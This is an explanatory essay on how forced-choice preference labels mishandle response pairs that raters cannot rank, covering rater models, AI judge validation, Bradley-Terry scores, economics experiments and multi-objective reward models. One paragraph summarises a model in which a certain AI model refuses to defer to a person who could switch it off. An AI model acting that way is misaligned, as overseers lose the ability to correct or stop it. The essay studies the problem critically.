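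Draft A leads B by 4 points in feeling and trails it by 4 in order. The average gap is zero, so she chooses A half the time. A+ trails B by only 3.5 points in order. The average gap is now 0.25 in A+'s favour, with a standard deviation of 0.05 × 7.5 = 0.375, so she chooses A+ about 75 per cent of the time.

Now suppose she compares a draft that scores 6.25 for both feeling and order with one that scores 6 for both. The average gap is again 0.25, but here the gap is the same whatever weight she draws, so she always chooses the first draft. A+ also beats A by an average of 0.25, and she always chooses A+. In the next table, the average gap stays at 0.25 while the trade-off gets larger.

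| Lead in feeling | Lead in order | Chance of choosing the leading draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 92% |
| 4 | −3.5 | 75% |
| 6 | −5.5 | 67% |

A pair involves a trade-off when each response is ahead on one of the two merits. This rater reverses her choice only on such pairs, and she does so more often as the two leads grow, even though the average gap stays the same. Her choices can therefore look like noise that is larger on some pairs than on others.

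The usual model of noise assumes that each response has one true score, which the rater perceives with a random error of the same typical size every time. One response scores higher, so when she chooses the other, the label is wrong. Under the sampled-weight model, she isn't making this kind of error, because almost every choice between A and B follows from a weighting that the criterion permits. If the pair is unranked and she chooses A on Monday and B on Tuesday, the two labels are equally good reports of how the drafts compare, but neither is a true report that one is better.

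Benavoli and colleagues use this result to argue that forced choices could make an AI assistant less willing to accept supervision. In their model, the assistant can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. If the assistant is certain what she wants but believes she sometimes errs, it never defers, because deferring only gives her a chance to make a mistake. A rational person forced to choose between incomparable options looks like someone who errs. Letting her report that the options are incomparable removes this problem. But the argument applies only if the assistant is certain what she wants. In the same model, an uncertain assistant may still defer to someone who errs, and preference labels would rarely justify certainty.

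The sampled-weight model assumes that people draw a new weight each time they choose. The paper calls this assumption reasonable but does not test it on human raters, and it notes that other ways of settling trade-offs also make a rational person look error-prone. Real raters may not draw a new weight each time. Someone who remembers her last answer, or who settles on one weighting for the day, will repeatedly label the same pair the same way. Her consistency would look like a strong preference even though the pair is unranked.

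The percentages depend on the rater as well as the criterion. If she drew her weights evenly from the range 0.4 to 0.6, she would choose A+ over B about 67 per cent of the time instead of 75, even though the drafts and the guideline were the same. The share of labels for A+ therefore does not measure how close A+ comes to being better than B.

### Raters who would accept either answer

So far the labels have come from one rater, but labs collect them from many people, who may disagree about which answers are acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study rating tasks in which a rater may find more than one answer reasonable. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, calls all the answers a rater considers reasonable her response set. A forced-choice format makes her select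 one answer from that set, and Guerdan and colleagues call the resulting variation a forced-choice selection effect.

For the eulogies, suppose 20 per cent of raters accept only the answer "A is better", 20 per cent accept only "B is better", and 60 per cent think either answer is reasonable. When raters in the last group have to choose, they pick A four times in five.

| Answers the raters accept | Share of raters | Labels for A | Labels for B |
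|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Only B | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Either | 60% | 48% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | 68% | 32% |

Response A gets 68 per cent of the labels, although only 20 per cent of raters reject B as an answer and the same share reject A. A's lead comes entirely from the undecided raters, who may pick it because it is longer or because its first line catches their attention.

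Selection effects can even make the labels favour the response that more raters reject. If 10 per cent of raters accept only A, 30 per cent accept only B, and the remaining 60 per cent pick as before, A still wins 58 per cent of the labels, although three times as many raters reject A as reject B.

Guerdan and colleagues separate selection effects from genuine differences in how raters read the task and from lapses of attention. They prove that we can calculate the distribution of forced choices from the distribution of response sets if we know how often raters lapse and how they pick from each set. Calculating the distribution of response sets from forced choices requires information that forced-choice labels don't include. In the table, 48 of the 68 raters who chose A would also have accepted B. To find this out, a lab would have to ask at least some raters for every answer they accept.

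The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that, on a given item, everyone with the same response set picks in the same way. In practice, one undecided rater may habitually take the longer draft and another the shorter. But the size of A's lead in the table depends only on how often the undecided raters pick A overall, so they don't all need the same habit.

A response set containing both answers does not show that a pair is unranked. The rater may think the drafts are tied and regard either label as harmless, or she may be unsure what the guideline means. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, identifies two sources of such uncertainty. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what its author intended, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". The framework describes what a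 forced choice does to the raters' opinions, whatever their reason for accepting both answers.

The study tests AI judges, language models that rate the outputs of other AI systems in place of people. To evaluate a judge, researchers usually collect several human ratings of each item, combine them into a single "gold label", and measure how often the judge agrees with it. This measure can be misleading if people and the judge choose differently when more than one answer is reasonable.

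Suppose every human rater accepts either answer about the eulogies, and most pick A, so the gold label is A. One AI judge also accepts either answer but happens to pick B. Another accepts only A. The check scores the second judge higher, although the first judge, like the raters, accepts either answer.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 real-world rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges selected by standard forced-choice checks performed up to 31 per cent worse than judges selected by a method that uses response sets, though the typical shortfall was smaller. The experiments didn't measure how selection effects change a reward model or an assistant trained with one.

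The earlier version of the paper suggests that the problem extends to rankings of assistants. LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate from votes how often one assistant's answers beat another's. If selection effects distort the votes, they will distort these estimates too. The concern is weaker for LMArena than for strictly forced choices, because its voters can declare a tie.

### What Bradley-Terry makes of an even split

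If raters choose A in k out of n labels, the Bradley-Terry model fits those labels best when it predicts that A wins a share k/n of the time. This fixes the gap between the scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( k / (n − k) )

The 68 to 32 split in the table gives a gap of about 0.75 in A's favour. An even split gives equal scores, because k / (n − k) is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

An even split could arise because the drafts are exactly tied, because they are unranked and every rater picks at random, or because half the raters firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B. The fitted scores are equal in all three cases. Similarly, Wang argues that an AI agent could give two options equal probability because they are equally good or because it is simply uncertain, and not only because the choice is hard.

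Equal scores are a sensible treatment of an unranked pair if nobody ever compares A or B with anything else, because training then favours neither draft. But once A+ is in the data, equal scores for A and B imply that A+ should beat B exactly as often as it beats A.

Suppose a lab collects the same number of labels for each pair of drafts. Raters always choose A+ over A, but they split evenly when comparing B with either one. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B halfway between A and A+.

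| Pair | What the raters do | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | A+ wins 100% | A+ wins 82% |
| A+ against B | Even split | A+ wins 68% |
| B against A | Even split | B wins 68% |

So the model ranks A+ above B and B above A, although the raters favoured neither draft when they compared B with A+ or with A. It also underestimates how reliably they prefer A+ to A, the only pair on which they agreed. No other scores would fit these labels better, because the mismatch comes from giving each draft a single number.

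Division among raters causes a different problem. Suppose half the raters give feeling 30 per cent of the weight and the other half give it 70 per cent. Half the raters then prefer the earlier compromise draft, C, to A, and half prefer it to B, so all three drafts get equal scores. The scores don't show that A and B are each the favourite of half the raters while C is nobody's first choice.

### What repeated labels can separate

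A lab can rule out some causes of an even split by collecting more labels on the same drafts. The table shows what to expect from each cause when raters also compare A and B with A+. For ordinary noise, it assumes errors large enough that a draft that leads by 0.25 wins 75 per cent of the time.

| Cause of the even split between A and B | Does one rater contradict herself on A and B? | A+ against B | A+ against A |
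|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie, and raters see every improvement | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Exact tie, with ordinary noise | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| Unranked, and raters draw fresh weights | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Unranked, and raters pick at random | Yes | 50% | 100% |
| One draft is better, but nobody can tell which | Yes | About 50% | 100% |
| Half the raters weigh feeling at 30%, half at 70% | No | 50% | 100% |

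If the raters are attentive, an exact tie is the easiest cause to identify, because A+ beats B every time. This is the small-improvement test using frequencies instead of a single judgement. If the raters are noisy, the lab can compare the last two columns. Under ordinary noise, A+ should beat B and A equally often, since B and A have the same score. If A+ always beats A but often loses to B, a single score with uniform noise can't explain the results.

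But noise that varies from pair to pair can, so the lab would also need the earlier check, with two drafts that tell different stories but have the same strengths. A rater who draws fresh weights will always choose the repaired draft, because it is at least as good on both merits, but a rater who can't spot small differences between unrelated texts will sometimes choose the other one.

To identify a divided population, the lab must show the same pair to the same people more than once. Raters who firmly disagree will each repeat their answer, while raters who pick at random will contradict themselves. The test fails if raters remember what they chose, or if each has a fixed habit such as picking the longer draft. The lab could wait a few weeks before repeating the pair or swap the drafts' positions, but neither would remove a preference for longer drafts.

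These comparisons also need many labels. If a rater is equally likely to choose A+ or B, she will still choose A+ at least seven times in about one in six runs of ten labels, so ten labels can't reliably distinguish a 50 per cent chance of choosing A+ from a 75 per cent chance. With 100 labels, she would choose A+ at least 65 times in fewer than one run in 500. Few people would give independent answers to the same question 100 times, so in practice the lab would have to pool labels from many raters, and pooled labels can't show whether any one rater contradicts herself.

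Repeated labels are even less informative about Wang's third reading, on which the rater forms a preference by deliberating. Once she has formed it, her answers will be as steady as those of someone who preferred A all along. If the lab has labels from before and after she deliberated, it may see her answers change from mixed to steady. But the same pattern would appear if she had learned something new, such as how long the chapel allows for the eulogy.

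An unranked pair is hardest to distinguish from a pair in which one draft is better but nobody can tell which. Wang holds that choices alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. Wang is too pessimistic about equality, because comparisons with A+ can reveal a tie when raters notice small improvements, but seems right about uncertainty. A rater guessing which draft is better and a rater picking between unranked drafts can produce the same labels for every pair in the table, however many labels the lab collects.

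## What have experiments shown about people who cannot rank two options?

Forced choices can look the same whether a pair is unranked or the rater can't tell which response is better. Economists looking for gaps in people's preferences have therefore let participants accept several options, postpone a choice, leave it to chance or decline to answer. Most of these experiments use money or consumer goods. They test whether a person can rank two options, not whether one of them is better.

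Ordinary choices aren't enough because, as Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, points out, they reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we assume completeness.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may still be able to tell indifference from indecision. Their approach relaxes the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard rule of consistent choice. Under this rule, if you would accept A from one set of options that includes B, you never accept B and reject A from another set that includes both.

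The eulogies show why an undecided person might break the rule. Suppose the daughter would accept either draft when offered only A and B. If A+ were added, she would accept either A+ or B but no longer A, because A+ is the same draft with a repair. If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would have preferred A+ to both.

This criterion requires knowing every option a person would accept, but most experiments record only one. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 laboratory subjects choose several items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most subjects came close to maximising a consistent utility function, and most of these subjects treated at least one pair of different goods as tied. Exact ties in preference may therefore be more common than the differences between the goods suggest, perhaps because people ignore small differences.

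### Paying to postpone a choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sum of cash, at a small cost. According to Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, a subject could commit at once to the lottery with slightly larger prizes, commit at once to slightly more cash, or wait a week and then choose between the original lottery and the original cash.

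A subject who prefers either the lottery or the cash should take the improved version of the one she prefers. If she is indifferent, she should take either improvement, because waiting only loses her the bonus. So if she waits, she apparently can't rank the two. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete.

People may wait for reasons other than being unable to rank the options, which weakens this evidence. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, point out that the conclusion depends on an assumed link between incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, add that a subject's preferences may be unstable, or that she may expect to learn something useful during the week. Raters would probably use a "decide later" button for pairs they wanted to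 reread as well as pairs they couldn't rank.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl offered students a bet on either of two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing the right colour. The students knew the mix of colours in the first urn but not in the second. Over 21 decisions, the first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while the second stayed the same. Each time, a student could choose an urn or let a fair random device choose.

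Suppose a student thinks the second urn gives her a 42 per cent chance. She should prefer the first urn when its chance is higher than that, and the second when it is lower. On many standard theories of complete preferences, she should use the random device at most once, when the two urns are tied. If she can only say that the second urn's chance is between 33 and 47 per cent, she may use the device several times.

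Of the 35 students in the main analysis, 48 per cent used the device at least twice. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50, 10 per cent of a new group used it at least twice. So carelessness and an inability to notice small differences are unlikely to explain the first result. In a third experiment they raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20, and students used the device at higher winning chances for the known urn, as the theory of incomplete preferences predicts.

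These samples are small. Cettolin and Riedl recruited 55 students for the first experiment but excluded 20 who made a plainly inferior choice at one end of the series, although the results were similar when those students were included. A more basic problem is that some people may like to randomise, for example to spread their risk between the urns.

*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the published version, tests this second explanation. People who want the random device should pay a little for it, while people who use it only to avoid a choice they can't make have no reason to. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, about half of the people who used the device repeatedly were never willing to pay, and about a third always were. So treating everyone who randomises repeatedly as unable to rank the options overstates incompleteness, perhaps by a factor of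 two.

Halevy and colleagues use a stricter test. Their subjects bet on which of two shapes is larger, and can mix the two bets in any proportion. For each bet, they also say what known chance of winning would be equally good, and can give a range. If someone gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets and then mixes them equally, those answers don't fit even very general theories of complete preferences. Many choices fitted the standard theory, but the rest often didn't fit the more general theories either.

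One of the shapes is larger, however, so one of the bets wins. The subjects couldn't rank the bets because they couldn't see which shape was larger. Similarly, when a rater can't rank two eulogies, one may be better even though she can't tell which. Experiments of this kind can show that her preferences are incomplete, but not that neither eulogy is better.

### Forced and optional choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they can decline to choose. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, students saw every possible menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose a headset each time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second if that menu later determined the reward.

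The analysis covers 282 students. About a third of those who could postpone did so at least once, and these students postponed on nearly half of the menus. Of the students who had to choose every time, 57 per cent never contradicted an earlier choice, compared with 71 per cent of those who could postpone.

Scores on an indecisiveness questionnaire suggest that the gap came mostly from indecisive students. When students had to choose, 47 per cent of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, against 70 per cent of the most decisive third. When they could postpone, the figures were 78 and 72 per cent. We would expect this pattern if forced choice made undecided people contradict themselves.

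But people who make fewer choices also have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Correcting for how often random choices would look consistent reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to about four. A further experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference between the groups. Students who had to choose also became more consistent over time, so some of their early contradictions may have come from inexperience.

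Some students also postponed for reasons unrelated to ranking. In the first experiment, 58 postponed even when the menu contained a single headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these students, leaving 86 in that group, and report that the main results are stronger with them included. Still, because so many students paid to avoid choosing when there was nothing to compare, a postponed choice is weak evidence that someone can't rank the options.

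### Letting people say that they don't know

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 online participants to compare pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer that they didn't know how they ranked them. Nielsen and Rigotti told them that an algorithm would learn from their answers, ignoring any "I don't know" answers, and then choose a gamble for them. Participants therefore had a reason to rank two gambles only if they wanted the algorithm to learn from that ranking.

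About 39 per cent of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Not knowing the odds explained little of this, since 37 per cent still gave that answer in a version that stated the odds.

Participants also seemed to distinguish "I don't know" from "exactly the same". When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Participants tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and to say "I don't know" when the payoffs were very different. Drafts A and B resemble the gambles with very different payoffs, because they have different merits.

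The same people also made every comparison without the last two answers available. In 14 per cent of the cases where someone had ranked one gamble higher, they chose the other in this forced version. These reversals clustered on particular pairs, and were more common on pairs where more people said "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two sets of comparisons.

If we count every reversal as a hidden gap in someone's preferences, 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. This figure is weak evidence, because a person who slips on one question in 20 has a 92 per cent chance of slipping at least once in 50 questions, even if she can rank every pair. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't separate hidden gaps from choices that vary at random. The correlation is better evidence, because slips spread evenly over the questions would not produce it, but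 it would also appear if some pairs were just harder to judge.

Halevy and colleagues object that participants may not have had good reason to answer truthfully, and that someone who wanted a random mixture could not teach the algorithm this. Nielsen and Rigotti concede that they can't rule out misunderstandings about the algorithm, but they found few signs of manipulation. For example, people who ranked one gamble higher also chose it 86 per cent of the time when paid in the ordinary way.

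Forced choice would do little damage to preference labelling if raters could rank 97 per cent of response pairs, but gambles with two payoffs are much simpler than eulogies. When Nielsen and Rigotti made some comparisons deliberately complex and hid some of the payoffs, the share of people who said "I don't know" at least once rose to 76 per cent. We can't infer from either figure how often raters would say it about AI responses.

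### Moral choices made for algorithms

Moral choices are closer to a rater's work, since people make them on behalf of strangers and researchers use them to train algorithms. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh and colleagues study hypothetical choices about which patient should receive an organ. Participants can choose either patient or say they are undecided.

The paper nevertheless assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that a person gives exactly one of three answers: she prefers the first patient, prefers the second or is undecided. It does not assume that preferences are transitive, so it allows for the judgements in the small-improvement argument, in the way Raleigh described. An "undecided" button can therefore show that someone hesitates without showing whether the options are unranked.

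The model also assumes that each person has an underlying utility function that ranks the patients, but that other considerations sometimes stop her from choosing. Someone might think one patient would benefit more but refuse to decide who gets a kidney. Similarly, a rater could skip a pair because the topic upsets her, even though she knows which response is better.

In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people answer consistently by asking the same participants the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. They changed them more often when they took longer to answer and found the decision harder.

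Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers often treat this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But a changed choice doesn't prove that someone cannot rank the options, because preferences can change and still be complete, and the person may have misread the question.

### Disagreement and tie votes

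Datasets of AI responses rarely include repeated judgments of a pair by the same person, but they often include judgments from several people, and some include tie votes. Disagreement among those people or a tie vote does not necessarily mean that a pair is unranked.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement between raters into four broad classes: underspecified requests, differences in response style, refusals, and rater errors. They concluded that most of the disagreement was not just noise, contrary to the assumption behind standard reward models.

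None of these causes of disagreement requires an unranked pair. Suppose a user asks for "something for Dad's funeral", and one response is a eulogy while the other is a reading list of poems. Raters who guess differently about what she wants will disagree, but each may find the pair easy to rank. Raters may also disagree about style because one consistently favours brevity and another detail. An even split therefore has several possible causes, and raters who share a habit can agree even on an unranked pair.

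In the 2025 paper *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang and colleagues questioned whether a draw, or tie vote, on a public leaderboard means that two models are equally strong. In three datasets, ignoring draws when updating the models' ratings improved the accuracy of predictions of later votes by a relative 1 to 3 per cent. Draws were about 37 per cent more likely on requests rated very easy, and about 35 per cent more likely on highly objective ones.

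This suggests that many draws come from requests that both models answered correctly. If a user asks for the boiling point of water and both models get it right, the responses are plausibly tied. Unranked pairs should be more common among open-ended requests such as eulogies, where responses can have different merits. A lab that treated tie votes as reports of incomparability would therefore mislabel many equally good responses as incomparable.

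A tie vote is hard to interpret when the only answers are "A", "B" and "tie", because a rater may choose "tie" whatever the reason for her hesitation, or just to move on. Nielsen and Rigotti separated exact ties from other kinds of hesitation by giving people an additional answer.

### Can raters tell why they hesitate?

Wang doubts that more answer options would help, because ordinary raters can't be expected to tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. Philosophers took decades to distinguish these terms and still disagree about them.

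Nielsen and Rigotti's results partly answer this objection. Their participants had no training in decision theory, but they used "exactly the same" and "I don't know" for different kinds of pairs. Raters with no theory of incomparability can still notice that two drafts differ a great deal and that neither seems better.

The results support Wang on uncertainty. In one comparison, two gambles each paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb. If it was, they paid different amounts, which participants couldn't see. About 36 per cent said they didn't know how they ranked the gambles. That answer was reasonable, but only because Nielsen and Rigotti had hidden the amounts. People may naturally say "I don't know" either when they lack a fact or when they have all the facts and still can't rank the options.

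A lab can change the pair or the information and observe how raters' answers change, instead of relying on their explanations. Nielsen and Rigotti did this by stating the odds. Almost as many people still said "I don't know", so uncertainty about the odds can't have been the main cause, whatever the participants believed.

### A test for response pairs

A test for the eulogies could combine several of these methods. The lab would first write down the criterion, so that raters don't hesitate over what "better" means. Each rater would then compare A with B, A+ with B, and A with B+, mixed in among other pairs. Improving each draft in turn helps to distinguish a trade-off from imprecise judgement on a single scale. The rater would also compare A+ with A and B+ with B, to check that she sees both repairs as improvements.

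For every pair, she could choose either response or skip. She would get a new pair for each one she skipped, so that skipping wouldn't save her any work. The lab would also tell her that it won't train on skipped pairs, as Nielsen and Rigotti told their participants about the questions they couldn't answer.

The lab would repeat the comparisons a few weeks later with the drafts' positions swapped. Before a final comparison of A and B, it would give the rater facts that might settle the choice, such as the time allowed for the eulogy and what the daughter wants from it. The table shows what to expect from the rater for each reason she might hesitate over A and B, where hesitating means skipping the pair or changing her answer between sessions.

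| Why she hesitates over A and B | A+ against B | A against B+ | A against B with more facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drafts are exactly tied | Chooses A+ | Chooses B+ | Still hesitates |
| She lacks a fact about the funeral | Hesitates | Hesitates | Chooses one draft |
| The drafts are unranked | Hesitates | Hesitates | Still hesitates |
| One is better, but she doesn't know how much warmth matters | Hesitates | Hesitates | Still hesitates |

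The expectation for a tie assumes that the new facts don't favour either draft. The facts must also not change the criterion. If the lab told her that the daughter cares mainly about order, that would change how the merits count, so her new answer would not show that she had lacked a fact before.

Careless raters are unlikely to produce the pattern for an unranked pair. Someone who clicks at random among the three answers has a 1 in 729 chance of skipping all three main comparisons in both sessions. Someone who skips everything would also skip A+ against A and B+ against B, where an attentive rater should choose the repaired draft. Random clicking can easily produce changed answers, though, so skips are better evidence than reversals.

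The lab could also give a second group of raters the same pairs without the option to skip. If the pattern from the gambles holds, these raters will contradict themselves most often on the pairs the first group skips. This would show that some pairs are hard for raters in general, without relying on raters' explanations of why they hesitated. The comparisons with A+ and B+ would then help separate exact ties from the other hard pairs.

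No published study appears to have run this test on AI responses, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately. Messerli and Reuter collected small-improvement judgements, Nielsen and Rigotti compared forced and optional answers from the same people, and Boerstler and colleagues repeated their questions over two weeks.

The last two rows of the table are identical, so the test would not refute a follower of Regan. A lab could still use it to find the pairs that raters can't rank even with clear instructions and all the available facts.

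## Can reward models and AI judges represent an unranked pair?

Even if raters could report that a pair is unranked, a lab would need a reward model that can learn from the report. According to Bianconi, developers have usually discarded such pairs and counted a tie as half a vote for each option. A single-score model trained on the remaining labels can't learn that raters were unable to rank some pairs.

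Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep unranked pairs and give them their own label. Their rater can prefer the first option, prefer the second, be indifferent between them, or call them incomparable. They use "incomparable" in the mathematical sense, for any unranked pair. The options are trajectories, step-by-step records of what an agent did, but an assistant's response can count as one.

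### Four labels from several hidden scores

In this setting, the rater has a hidden score for each merit of an option. To compare two eulogies, she looks at how far one leads the other in feeling and in order, and these leads determine how likely she is to give each label. Bianconi, who is also an author of the paper, set out in his thesis what a rational rater should do in the extreme cases:

- If one response is far ahead on every merit, she almost certainly calls it better.
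- If the two are level on every merit, she calls them indifferent.
- If each is far ahead on some merit, she almost certainly calls them incomparable.

He adds that she should never say "incomparable" when one response is better by the same amount on every merit, and that her chances of giving each label should shift steadily between the extreme cases. Drago and colleagues require only that the right label be the most likely of the four in each extreme case.

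They also note that a pair may be called incomparable either because the request is ambiguous or the information incomplete, or because the merits conflict. Their model covers only the second reason, so if a rater clicks "incomparable" because she doesn't know how long the chapel allows, the model will treat her answer as evidence that the merits conflict.

### Why the fourth label makes training harder

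Developers fit the scores to the labels by minimising a loss, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill on a convex loss can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point.

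Bianconi shows that the fourth label rules this out. Suppose one eulogy is ahead of the other by x in feeling and behind it by x in order, and let c(x) be the chance that the rater says "incomparable". If x is negative, the first eulogy is behind in feeling and ahead in order.

| Size of the trade-off, x | Chance of "incomparable", c(x) | Loss, −ln c(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Large and negative | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
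| 0 | 0 | Infinite |
| Large and positive | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |

The loss is not convex. A convex loss would be no higher at the centre than the average of its values at x and −x, but this loss is infinite at the centre, and that average is close to zero for a large x. The loss is still not convex if a rater says "incomparable" by mistake 1 per cent of the time at the centre, because its value there is still about 4.6.

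Drago and colleagues prove a stronger result from their weaker conditions. Suppose the losses for all four labels were convex along the trade-off.

1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the most likely of four labels, so its chance is above a quarter and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so this chance is a constant, p.
2. At the centre, "indifferent" is more likely than "incomparable", so p is less than a half.
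3. The chance of "indifferent" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would make it at least as high there as at the centre, and so higher than p. But "incomparable" is the most likely label at the ends.
4. At the ends, the two "better" labels therefore share the remaining 1 − p, which is more than a half. Neither can reach p, so both stay above zero. Their losses level off too, so their chances are also constant.
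5. The chance of "indifferent" must then be constant as well, and since it is zero at the ends, it is zero at the centre. But "indifferent" was supposed to be the most likely label there.

Without convexity, training may stop at scores that no small change would improve, even though better scores exist. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error. Part of the bound grows with the share of incomparable labels and doesn't shrink with more data. They also give a method for finding the best scores when there are two merits, but the problem remains open for three or more.

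This result is about how hard the model is to train, not whether a reward model can represent an unranked pair. It also matters less for the reward models used to train AI assistants, because these are large neural networks whose losses aren't convex in their parameters even when every label is a plain choice between A and B.

### Models A, B and C

Bianconi's thesis proposes three models that turn each label's score into a probability as Bradley-Terry does. In Model A, the score for "better" is based on a response's total lead across all merits, and the score for "indifferent" is a constant. The score for "incomparable" depends on how unequal the leads on each merit are. Draft A leads B by 4 points in feeling and trails it by 4 in order, so its leads are very unequal and "incomparable" gets a high score.

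Model B calculates a separate score for every combination of being ahead on some merits and behind on others. It can express about as much as Model A but takes far more computation, since ten merits have 1,022 such combinations.

Model C drops the label "indifferent" and keeps the loss convex by making the score for "incomparable" a constant. "Incomparable" then becomes likely whenever the two totals are close, however the leads are distributed, just as a tie does in a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Drago and colleagues describe two versions of such a model. Rao and Kupper (1967) proposed a threshold below which a judge can't detect a difference between two scores. Davidson (1970) made a tie most likely when the scores are equal, and Model C has the same form as his version, with "incomparable" in place of "tie".

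A model that allows ties can't represent the eulogies, because its predictions depend only on the difference between two total scores. If feeling and order count equally, A+ beats A and B by the same margin. The model must then predict the same labels for both comparisons, even though raters see A+ as a clear improvement on A and can't rank it against B.

Drago and colleagues' own model is close to Model A but adds a parameter, γ, for how sensitive the rater is to conflict. If f is the first response's lead in feeling and g its lead in order, the scores for the four labels are

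first better: (f + g) / 2

second better: −(f + g) / 2

indifferent: α

incomparable: γ × |f − g| / √2 + β

The constants α and β reflect how readily the rater says "indifferent" or "incomparable".

If β is zero, γ sets a range of admissible weights on feeling, from 0.5 − γ/√2 to 0.5 + γ/√2. "First better" is more likely than "incomparable" exactly when the first response has the higher total at every weight in that range. A γ of about 0.14 gives the range from 0.4 to 0.6 used earlier. The next table applies this to the eulogies, with α set to 1 and every lead multiplied by ten so that the rater seldom errs.

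| Pair | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 73% | Under 1% | 16% | 10% |
| A against B | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 99% |
| A+ against B | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 99% |
| Redraft against B | 98% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |

These verdicts match the earlier partial order, so a reward model can represent an unranked pair if it has several scores and a label for such pairs. The main fault of Pareto dominance is that it leaves too many pairs unranked. Such a model avoids this because a large enough lead on one merit can make up for a small deficit on another.

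A lab can't infer the range of admissible weights from the labels, however. Drago and colleagues show that a smaller γ, combined with hidden scores that differ more between merits, gives exactly the same chances, so they fix γ in advance. A lab that wanted to know how much weight raters allow for feeling would need another method, such as asking them to score each merit separately.

The model also works less well with more than two merits, because it uses only the total of the leads and how widely they are spread. Suppose one response is 3 points ahead in warmth, 3 behind in order and level in accuracy. In another pair, one response is about 3.46 points ahead in warmth and 1.73 behind in both order and accuracy. The total and the spread are the same for both pairs, so the model predicts the same labels, even though accuracy is part of the conflict only in the second. With two merits, the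 labels determine the hidden scores, except for γ's effect and which merit is which.

With four or more merits, no value of γ both meets the conditions for extreme cases and guarantees that a response is more likely to be labelled "better" than "incomparable" when it is at least as good on every merit and better on one. Labelling guidelines often list more than three merits, so a lab would have to group them or use a different model.

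### Tests with simulated raters

Bianconi tested his models on simulated raters whose labels came from known hidden scores. In one test, the rater had two hidden scores and labelled 5,000 random pairs. Models A and B could each closely reproduce the other's labelling. When the rater followed Model A or B, the gap between Model C's predicted probabilities and the rater's was 16 to 31 times that of the matching model. Model C also learned nearly the same score for every merit, so in effect it learned a single total.

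Another test used a five-by-five grid in which an agent could earn rewards for reaching a goal, staying in the upper rows and keeping away from obstacles. The simulated rater labelled all 44,850 pairs of 300 random walks. Models A and B predicted the labels with F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Ten runs from different starting points ended with similar losses, so the lack of convexity did little harm here. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained without the incomparable pairs learned roughly the average of the separate rewards.

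Model B needed many labels, though, and most of them had to be right. Its F1 score was 0.68 with 5,000 pairs and 0.31 with 500. When the rater replaced one label in ten with a random wrong one, the score for the full set of pairs fell to 0.71.

The October 2026 revision of Drago and colleagues' paper has a newer example on a similar grid, again with a simulated rater. With two objectives, their model recovered the hidden rewards well, apart from shifts that don't affect comparisons. With three objectives, it wrongly attributed part of the penalty for approaching obstacles to the other two rewards, as we would expect if the labels can't separate three merits. Drago and colleagues leave tests with several environments and imperfect raters to future work.

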